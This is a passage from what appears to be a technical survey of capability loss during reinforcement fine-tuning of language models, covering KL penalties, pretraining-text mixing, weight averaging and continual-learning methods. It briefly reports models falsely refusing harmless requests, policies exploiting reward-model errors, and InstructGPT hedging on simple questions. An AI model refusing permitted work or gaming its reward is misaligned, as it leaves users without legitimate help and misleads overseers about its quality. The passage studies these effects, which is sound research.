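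Too much drift can also cause false refusals, in which a model refuses harmless requests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. They tuned the penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that level. A false refusal is a clear case of a suppressed ability, since the model may still be able to answer.

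The model still learned to refuse harmful requests when its divergence was kept below 6. On one set of these requests, the share it wrongly accepted fell from 91.4% to 0.4%. False refusals were at most 1.4% on the three safety test sets when the model sampled at low temperature, about the same as before PPO. Janiak and colleagues give no refusal rates for higher divergences, and total KL divergence depends on answer length, so these results don't show that 6 is the right limit for other projects.

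Both of these experiments used a learned reward model. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, instead rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems, and there a small penalty made almost no difference. They pretrained small models from scratch on three collections of worked solutions, each in a different format: a Python function, program code between special tags, or ordinary prose. Because the formats were easy to recognize, they could see which pretrained habits survived PPO.

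A 150-million-parameter model trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 switched almost entirely to one answer format during its first pass through the GSM8K training problems. Accuracy rose most during the switch, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training, a sign that its answers had become less varied. Removing the penalty gave similar results. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 preserved some of the prose answers and kept the 64-attempt share stable, with about the same accuracy on single attempts.

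The size of the penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a change of format moves a whole answer 20 nats from the starting model. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.02, which is trivial next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At 0.01 it is 0.2, enough to offset a modest difference in accuracy between formats.

GRPO converged on one format even with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened because of where the penalty appears in the loss, though GRPO's rescaling of rewards could also have weakened the penalty. These runs tested whether solution formats survived in small mathematical models, so they provide little evidence about whether a penalty would preserve translation ability or general knowledge.

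### Drift on other prompts

The KL penalty has the same blind spot as clipping, because the program computes it only on prompts from the new task. Luo and colleagues make this their main objection to current practice, and they prove a bound on the damage in terms of drift on the earlier task:

$$\big|J_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) - J_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

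The left side is the change in average reward on an earlier task between the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, saved after training on that task, and the current policy $\pi$. The same argument works for a pretrained ability if $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the starting model. The right side has three factors:

- $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. It is 1 if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
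- $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. A small change at each token adds up over a long answer.
- $\bar D$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\|\pi)$ per token, measured on prompts from the earlier task and on partial answers written by the old policy.

The proof begins with the fact that average reward can't change by more than $B$ times the total variation between the two distributions over answers. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H\bar D$.

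The bound identifies the relevant quantity but is far too loose to be a guarantee. With $B = 1$ and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit in Luo and colleagues' own experiments, it rules out a loss of more than 10 points only if $\bar D$ stays below 0.00001. Above about 0.001, it allows a total loss of performance. The actual loss can be much smaller, because many changes in wording do not affect whether an answer is right.

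Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on new-task prompts predicted forgetting well, which may seem to contradict this objection. Luo and colleagues reply that this divergence can stand in for drift on earlier tasks only when the new and old prompts are similar enough. Also, drift on new and old prompts may rise together across ordinary runs because both depend on the same weights, but a penalty on drift on new prompts alone need not reduce drift on old prompts by as much.

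### A test on five tasks in a row

To test this, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, on five tasks in sequence. The tasks covered medical images, route finding, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the starting models did poorly, because earlier tests of forgetting may have used material the models had seen in pretraining. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the smaller models trained for a total of 2,700 steps.

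They compared SFT, GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole answer. They also tested their own method, continual policy optimization (CPO), which is GSPO with an added penalty on weight changes. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, in percent, measured immediately after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence.

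| Model and method | Just after training | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the ordinary KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, fails to reduce forgetting and makes learning worse. But in their results, the penalty reduced forgetting by about four or five points in both the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models. It reduced learning by less than a point in the 4-billion-parameter model, which ended 3.7 points higher than it did without the penalty. The 2-billion-parameter model learned seven points less and ended two points lower. The researchers didn't run GRPO with a penalty on the 8-billion-parameter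 model.

Almost all of the difference in final accuracy comes from route finding. On that task, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it, while the 2-billion-parameter model ended at 4.4% with it and 17.1% without it. On the other four tasks, the runs with a penalty averaged less than one percentage point higher in both models. Because each setting was run only once and the route-finding results were erratic, this test can't establish whether the penalty helps or harms.

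They also measured abilities outside the five tasks, using 11 public benchmarks for models that read images.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 50.1 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| 4B | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| 8B | 59.7 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

GRPO without a penalty lost 4.7 to 6.4 points, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost no loss in most of their GRPO runs. The longer sequence, higher learning rate and less familiar tasks may all have contributed to the difference. This comparison doesn't include GRPO with the KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would have protected these general abilities.

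The averages also hide large changes on individual tests. CPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by almost five points, but the model's score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4. SFT did worst in every row, but some of its loss may come from answering too briefly, since the SFT models were trained on answers alone while the reinforcement-learning models practiced step-by-step reasoning.

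### Penalizing drift where it matters

CPO tries to limit drift on earlier prompts without storing any of them. For small changes in the weights, the divergence on an earlier task is approximately

$$\bar D \approx \tfrac12 \sum_k F_k\,(\Delta\theta_k)^2,$$

where $\Delta\theta_k$ is the change in weight $k$, and $F_k$ measures how strongly the old policy's outputs depend on that weight. (The approximation ignores interactions between weights.) Computing $F_k$ requires old prompts and extra passes through the network. Luo and colleagues assume instead that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones the task depends on.

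After each task, CPO adds these weights to a protected set. It takes the top 2.5% from each weight matrix in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the top 10% in the smallest model. While the model learns later tasks, CPO penalizes the average absolute change in the protected weights.

The theoretical case for this shortcut is weak because it assumes plain gradient steps, in which weights with larger gradients move further. Luo and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, which removes much of that difference. Their experiments support the shortcut better. When they protected randomly chosen weights instead, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 56.2%, about the same as plain GSPO and far below CPO's 67.3%. Penalizing squared changes gave 57.4%, probably because a squared penalty is almost zero for small changes, so many of them can accumulate.

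CPO would have no effect on an agent that learns only one task, because the protected set is empty until the first task ends. It protects what the model learned in earlier fine-tuning, and any benefit to pretrained abilities comes later in the sequence of tasks.

A more direct remedy is to compute the KL penalty on other prompts. In supervised training, Marek and colleagues found that a KL penalty on the earlier data kept the old predictions fixed while the model learned the new data. A PPO developer could similarly compute the penalty on a collection of general prompts, using the frozen copy of the starting model, but this would require extra computation.

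Other supervised tests of a KL penalty produced conflicting results. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions with a KL penalty computed on the new-task answers. Weak penalties had almost no effect on forgetting, while stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used low-rank adapters, found that a KL penalty substantially reduced forgetting even at a coefficient of 0.001, with no loss of learning. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in text similar to the model's original training data, worked best.

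A penalty that fails under SFT might still be strong enough under PPO, where drift is usually smaller.

### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Developers who train models to reason often set $\beta$ to zero. Luo and colleagues cite DAPO and GSPO as examples of removing the penalty to improve learning. When a program checks the final answer, the penalty loses its best-established use, which is to keep the model from exploiting a learned reward model.

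The penalty can also hinder changes that developers want. A model that learns to plan, check its work and start again will write text quite unlike the starting model's. If a 5,000-token solution diverges from the starting model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, its total divergence is 50 nats. When the penalty is part of the reward and $\beta = 0.05$, this subtracts 2.5, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Shorter solutions would receive a smaller penalty, so the penalty could discourage long reasoning even when it helps.

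Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation. Training no longer requires a frozen copy of the starting model, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, or an extra pass through that copy for every rollout.

Experiments offer some support for dropping the penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that PPO without a penalty matched PPO with a small one, and Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO seldom increased forgetting. But both teams used tasks close to what the starting model could already do. Luo and colleagues measured losses in ability after running GRPO and GSPO without a penalty, so a developer who drops it should still test general abilities, especially after a long run on unfamiliar tasks.

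### Protecting an ability from later fine-tuning

An ability that survives reinforcement learning may still disappear when someone fine-tunes the model again. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prepare the policy for this in advance. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), changes the objective of GRPO to

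$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{Q}[r]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Here $Q$ is any model that later fine-tuning might produce, as long as its average divergence from the policy is at most $\rho$. Training maximizes the lowest reward that any such model would get. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.

The worst case has the same form as the optimal policy above, but with the sign reversed. It is proportional to $\pi\,e^{-r/\lambda}$, so it makes low-reward answers more common. The reward part of the objective then becomes

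$$-\lambda \log \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ prepares for larger changes. As $\lambda$ grows, this expression approaches the average reward and FRPO turns into GRPO.

FRPO favors policies whose rewards are consistent. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in 90% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Ordinary training favors the second because its average reward is higher, at 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, FRPO scores the first at 0.8 but the second at only 0.45, because the second fails 94% of the time in its worst case. With $\lambda = 2$, the second scores 0.87 and again ranks above the first.

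Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with GRPO and FRPO, and both reached 73.0% on MATH500. They then fine-tuned each model with SFT on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, below the 56.6% it had before reinforcement learning, while the FRPO model with $\lambda = 2$ kept 64.5%. Both gained about five points on a programming benchmark, so FRPO's better retention of mathematics did not come from learning less programming. These scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

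The model kept 53.6% at $\lambda = 0.5$ but 44.5% at $\lambda = 10$, hardly more than with GRPO. The best value depends on how much the rewards vary. In experiments on safety training, where rewards varied about a tenth as much, $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best. In those experiments, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than GRPO models after further fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics.

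FRPO protects the behavior that the reward measures but has no comparable effect on other abilities. After safety training and then fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral models trained with either GRPO or FRPO scored nearly the same on MMLU and HumanEval, and the FRPO model scored one point lower on IFEval.

In the same experiment, Mistral showed some forgetting during the safety training itself. Its IFEval score fell from 39.6 to 34.4 with GRPO and to 36.6 with FRPO, although both objectives included a KL penalty. Its MMLU score barely changed. The evidence is a drop of a few points in one model, but it fits the objection that a penalty on training prompts doesn't reliably protect behavior on other prompts.

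Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that lowering $\beta$ helped FRPO find policies that better withstood later fine-tuning. A strong penalty may therefore make newly learned behavior easier to lose.

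## Ability lost in training on human preferences, and ways to recover it

Many chat models learn from human judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers train a reward model on those judgments, then use PPO or a similar algorithm to train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Work on this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produced the first detailed measurements of how much general ability models lose during PPO. In 2022, GPT-3 lost up to 18 points on reading comprehension and 13 on translation during RLHF. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates recovered most of the loss, while a much stronger KL penalty did not. More recent models usually lose less, but some loss still occurs.

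The usual name for this loss is the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the pretrained weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the weights after all the alignment training. This includes any damage from SFT. Some researchers instead compare the final model with $\pi_0$, the model that PPO started from, which leaves SFT's share out.

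### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the first detailed figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3 in three stages to produce the InstructGPT models. First, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers to about 13,000 prompts written by customers and contractors. They then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used PPO to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on another 31,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02.

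The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. The last column is for PPO-ptx, the version with pretraining text mixed in. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC contain questions about passages of text, and their F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

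| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
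| SST (positive or negative sentiment) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

Plain PPO scored below GPT-3 on six of the eight tests. The largest falls were 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 14.4 on WSC and 13.4 on translation. WSC has only 104 questions, so its fall amounts to 15 answers. The average fall over all eight tests was 7.0 points, compared with 0.5 for SFT alone.

This suggests that PPO caused most of the loss, but PPO did not start from the SFT model in the table. The model in the table had 16 passes through the example answers, whereas PPO's starting model had two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The starting model had therefore probably lost less ability, which would make PPO's share of the loss slightly larger.

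Some of the loss is probably a change in how the model words its answers. If the reference answer to a DROP question is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second largest group was 25 to 44", the answer is right, but its F1 score is only about 0.55 because five of its eight words aren't in the reference. Without worked examples to show the expected format, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1. With examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so it hadn't lost the underlying ability. The PPO model also improved but remained 7.5 points behind, perhaps because it had lost some ability or because it kept its own style despite the examples.

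### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

PPO-ptx adds a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Its objective is

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer, $r$ the reward model's score, and $z$ a piece of text from the pretraining data $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$. The first part is ordinary PPO training with a KL penalty. The second is the objective the model had in pretraining, with a weight of $\gamma = 27.8$. For each small batch, the program computes the two gradients separately, adds them together and takes one step.

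The new term covers abilities that the KL penalty can miss, because that penalty is computed only on prompts from the new task. Pretraining text includes translations, questions about passages and much else, so an update that damages the model's ability to handle them now makes the objective worse.

PPO-ptx brought the average over the eight tests to 1.6 points above GPT-3, mostly because of a 15-point gain on RTE. It matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but remained 3.2 points behind on translation and 1.9 behind on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was 4.5 points behind on SQuADv2 and 12.3 behind on DROP.

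Labelers liked answers from PPO-ptx about as much as those from plain PPO, though slightly less for the larger models on prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

Mixing in pretraining text undid some of PPO's improvement in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time. Plain PPO raised this to 75% and PPO-ptx to 69%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 19% for GPT-3, 52% for plain PPO and 29% for PPO-ptx, so the pretraining text removed about 70% of the gain. Pretraining text contains many misconceptions, and rewarding the model for predicting it may well bring some of them back.

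PPO-ptx also doubled the training time for Ouyang and colleagues, who used eight pretraining examples for every PPO rollout, or about two million in all. With four per rollout, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. The protection also weakened in long runs. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

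### Why a stronger KL penalty did not repair the loss

A KL penalty would be a simpler remedy because it needs no pretraining data. In the first of two tests, Ouyang and colleagues kept pretraining text in the training mix and asked people to rate the answers at different KL coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes if there is no penalty, and it can barely learn if the penalty is very strong.

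In the second test, they removed the pretraining text and raised the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The 1.3-billion-parameter model still didn't fully recover on DROP or SQuADv2, and its reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. At a coefficient of 2.0, the best policy multiplies an answer's relative probability by only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, for each extra point of reward, compared with $e^{50}$ at 0.02. The strongest penalty should therefore have kept the policy very close to the reference model on customers' prompts, but the benchmark scores were still low.

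This result suggests that a penalty on training prompts doesn't protect behavior elsewhere, but SFT complicates the comparison. At this size, SFT alone lowered the SQuADv2 score from 58.9 to 46.6 with worked examples in the prompt, and the PPO model scored 48.1. If most of the loss came before PPO began, a penalty for leaving PPO's starting model couldn't restore it. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 as the reference in this test, which in principle rewards the policy for undoing SFT's changes, but only on the training prompts. They got similar results with the SFT model as the reference.

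In 2023, Alibaba reported training its Qwen chat models using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04, adding pretraining gradients to limit the loss of pretrained abilities (the "alignment tax"). With its reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, but not code or mathematics. The pretraining gradients helped only when there was far more pretraining data than PPO data. Giving these gradients too much weight hindered learning from the reward model, while giving them too little barely reduced the loss of abilities.

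InstructGPT's losses on SQuADv2 and DROP were in reading comprehension, so the two results conflict. The Qwen developers tied their finding to one particular reward model, and their models also had different pretraining and SFT. A penalty that protected reading comprehension in one project may not do so in another.

### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Another remedy leaves training alone and edits the finished model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, average each weight before and after preference training:

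$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before preference training, $\theta$ the weights after it, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. Because this takes no further training, a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ cheaply.

The experiments mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with published pretraining data. The model first learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and was then trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The alignment tax is measured against the model after SFT, so it excludes any ability lost during SFT itself. Most of the experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the policy generates 32 answers to each prompt and is fine-tuned on the one the reward model scores highest. The main comparisons were repeated with PPO and direct preference optimization.

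As the reward rose, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation declined steadily. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues plot these declines instead of listing the numbers, so they are hard to compare directly with InstructGPT's.

They then looked for the method that kept the most ability at each level of reward. They tried stopping training early, penalizing changes in the weights, training low-rank adapters, penalizing changes in the output probabilities, and averaging the weights repeatedly during training. All of these reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward, and averaging the weights once, after training, gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. For PPO, they compared averaging with KL penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients preserved more ability, but averaging preserved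 more at the same reward.

Averaging also did well against replay, which mixes pretraining text into training much as PPO-ptx does. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even when it used four times as much pretraining text as preference data. This pretraining text came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what the model had seen in pretraining. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a small sample leaves out much of what some abilities depend on.

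Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about PPO specifically, because only the one with the KL penalty used it. To test the other methods, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on the best answers saved from an earlier run, so the policy wasn't learning from its own fresh outputs.

### Why averaging might work

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each network relies on $n$ weak features of the input, any of which can fail. The two networks have $n_o$ features in common. If their tasks are similar, averaging them increases the quantity that determines accuracy by a factor of

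$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}.$$

The factor is 1.41 when the two networks share no features, because the averaged network has twice as many features and they are unlikely to fail together. It is 1 when their features are identical, so averaging gains nothing. Averaging also gains nothing when the tasks are unrelated, because one network's features don't help with the other's task.

The researchers therefore expected averaging to help most in the early layers, which handle basic features of words that every language task needs. When they averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved, as expected. However, the theory describes a single-layer classifier, so the result matches it only loosely.

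A simpler calculation also explains why averaging can give a good trade-off. Suppose general ability falls with the square of the distance from $\theta_0$, while the reward follows a curve of the same shape that peaks at $\theta$. Averaging the two sets of weights equally then gives 75% of the gain in reward with only 25% of the loss in ability. Real networks may not follow such simple curves, but any ability near its peak at $\theta_0$ will at first fall slowly as the weights move away.

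Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without lowering the reward. Read literally, their formula would give the trained model only a fifth of the weight. In the simple calculation above, that would keep only 36% of the gain in reward, so 0.2 may instead be the share given to the old weights. Testing several ratios is therefore safer than copying this one.

Another version of the method chooses a separate ratio for each of three groups of layers. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with direct preference optimization, it raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension scores rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but they required no further training of the weights, and no reported test score fell.

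Averaging doesn't always work. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. Averaging takes little enough compute to try after any PPO run, but it needs testing on each model.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

RLHF didn't lower the average exam score of GPT-4, which appeared a year after InstructGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, although scores rose on some exams and fell on others.

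*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the same base model with the released version on medical questions. The base model scored 3% to 5% higher, a difference that didn't appear in the exam average.

RLHF also damaged GPT-4's calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right. OpenAI found that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU and the final model was much less so.

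Calibration can get worse while exam scores stay the same, because an exam score depends only on which answer the model picks. Suppose a model gives an answer 60% probability, and such answers are right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.1 higher than the alternatives, the best policy at a KL coefficient of 0.02 multiplies the answer's odds by $e^5$, or 148, which raises its probability to 99.6%. The model still picks the same answer and is right just as often, but it is far too confident.

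*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports the same problem in Llama 2, where the chat version's probabilities were less well calibrated than those of the 70-billion-parameter base model. It also proposes asking chat models to state their confidence in words, which can give better-calibrated estimates. In such cases the model still has useful information about its own uncertainty, although its token probabilities no longer reflect it.

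RLHF can improve or worsen calibration, depending partly on the starting model. In *SuperHF* (2023), it slightly improved the calibration of a plain LLaMA model on MMLU, reducing the mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.016, but worsened calibration when training started from a version that already followed instructions. Developers who need reliable probabilities should therefore measure calibration before and after training.

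### Whether newer models still lose ability

Recent measurements show smaller losses than InstructGPT's, though few isolate PPO. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues raised the average score over 11 benchmarks by running PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning, which for most such models includes some training on preferences. Forgetting was low to moderate overall, higher in culture and general knowledge, and lower in larger models. Mathematical performance improved considerably, probably because the tuned models were better at using knowledge they already had.

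Preference training can reduce general ability. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, divided human preference data into groups and trained on each one separately with direct preference optimization. Training on any of the groups lowered the average score on general benchmarks, by 0.08 to 1.77 points. Unlike PPO, direct preference optimization doesn't train on fresh outputs from the policy, so PPO might have lowered the scores less with the same preferences.

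How much ability the model lost depended on the training data. In one test, pairs of answers were sorted into four groups by how strongly the starting model already favored one answer. Training on the group with the weakest initial preferences lowered the model's ability score by 0.08 points, while training on the group with the strongest lowered it by 0.84, for the same gain in alignment. Further training changes the weights but teaches the model little when it already agrees with the human choice, and changing its preference when it strongly disagrees takes a large update.

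Pairs whose two answers differed greatly in length also caused more forgetting. The drop was 0.38 points in the group with the smallest differences and 1.35 in the group with the largest. Kim and colleagues argue that the longer answer dominates the update because it has more tokens, whatever its quality. They propose filtering out both kinds of pair before training. PPO doesn't train the policy directly on these pairs, so the filter might not help with PPO.

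Aligning a model during pretraining can also reduce its abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI systems scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across benchmarks, although their MMLU and IFEval scores hardly changed.

### How much of the loss comes from PPO

SFT's share of the alignment tax varies widely. Over the eight tests with worked examples, SFT accounts for about 0.5 of the 7.0 points that the largest InstructGPT model lost, and 1.9 of the 3.7 points that the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost. On DROP without examples, SFT accounts for most of the largest model's loss. These shares are rough because PPO started from a different SFT model. But Lin and colleagues measured a tax relative to the instruction-tuned model, so preference training adds further losses.

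A flawed reward model can add to the damage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising with further training while the true quality of the answers stalled or fell. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a milder case in InstructGPT. They had told labelers to value humility, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

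However, even a perfect model of the labelers' preferences probably wouldn't have prevented most of the loss in translation and reading comprehension. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for. Nearly all the reward came from other kinds of prompt, so a policy could lose those abilities and still score well. PPO-ptx used the same reward model, pleased labelers about as much as plain PPO and kept most of the abilities, so high reward didn't require losing them.

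Lin and colleagues also found the loss with rejection sampling and direct preference optimization, so it is not specific to PPO's clipping or value model. Training on preferences reduced abilities far more than GRPO with checkable answers did in Chen and colleagues' models, which lost almost nothing. Differences in the starting models and rewards may explain this. Chen and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation, and their reward depended on whether the answer was correct. InstructGPT began as a model that continued text, and its reward depended on everything people notice about an answer, including its tone and length. PPO could therefore increase the reward by changing how the model wrote in general, which would lower its scores on tests that expect a few exact words. Retraining such a model briefly on the short-answer format, with questions that aren't in the tests, would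 show how much of the loss was only a change of style.

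## Agents that act over many steps

Training on human preferences usually scores one answer at a time. An agent that plays a game or works through a website may act dozens of times before it receives any reward, and each action changes what it sees next. While such an agent learns the early part of a task, it can lose skills it needs for the later part, because it rarely gets far enough to practice them. Experiments with game-playing and robot-control networks clearly show this loss. Language-model agents have other problems too, including collapses in which they get worse at the task they are training on. One PPO experiment tested four general benchmarks and found no loss on three and a small loss on the fourth.

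### What changes when the policy acts repeatedly

Suppose the text game takes 40 moves and still gives a reward only at the end. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a prediction error 40 moves after the first is weighted by only $0.95^{40}$, or 13%, in the first move's advantage. The rest of the credit depends on the value model's estimates, so errors in those estimates in the middle of the game distort what the agent learns about the beginning. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 passes the whole reward back but makes the advantage estimates noisier.

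Early errors also change what the agent sees later. If any bad move ruins the game, an agent that chooses well 97% of the time gets through 40 moves in 30% of games. Increasing its accuracy to 99% raises that share to 67%.

In PPO, the policy determines how often the model trains on each situation, whereas in SFT the dataset does. If only four games in a hundred reach the last room, nearly all of the gradient comes from earlier rooms. Those updates also change weights that the agent uses in the last room, and the batch contains almost no evidence of whether the agent can still play that room. Training on the policy's own outputs tends to keep its behavior close to the starting model's in situations it visits, but less so in those it doesn't reach.

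### Forgetting the later part of a task

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, identify two causes of this kind of forgetting. Their agents were not language models, and they counted forgetting only where it hurt performance on the new task. They divide a task into "close" situations, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" situations, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones.

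- **State coverage gap:** the pretrained agent is good at the far situations but not the close ones. For example, a robot arm can pick up objects but can't open the drawer that holds them. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to pick things up.
- **Imperfect cloning gap:** the agent has learned to imitate an expert and is decent everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom gets far. Fine-tuning then corrects its behavior in the close situations and damages it in the far ones.

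The second problem occurred in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. The agent had learned from 115 billion moves by a rule-based program, but it rarely left the first level and scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning with a version of PPO made it worse, and it didn't recover. When fine-tuning included a method to limit forgetting, the agent scored over 10,000 points, twice the previous record for a neural network.

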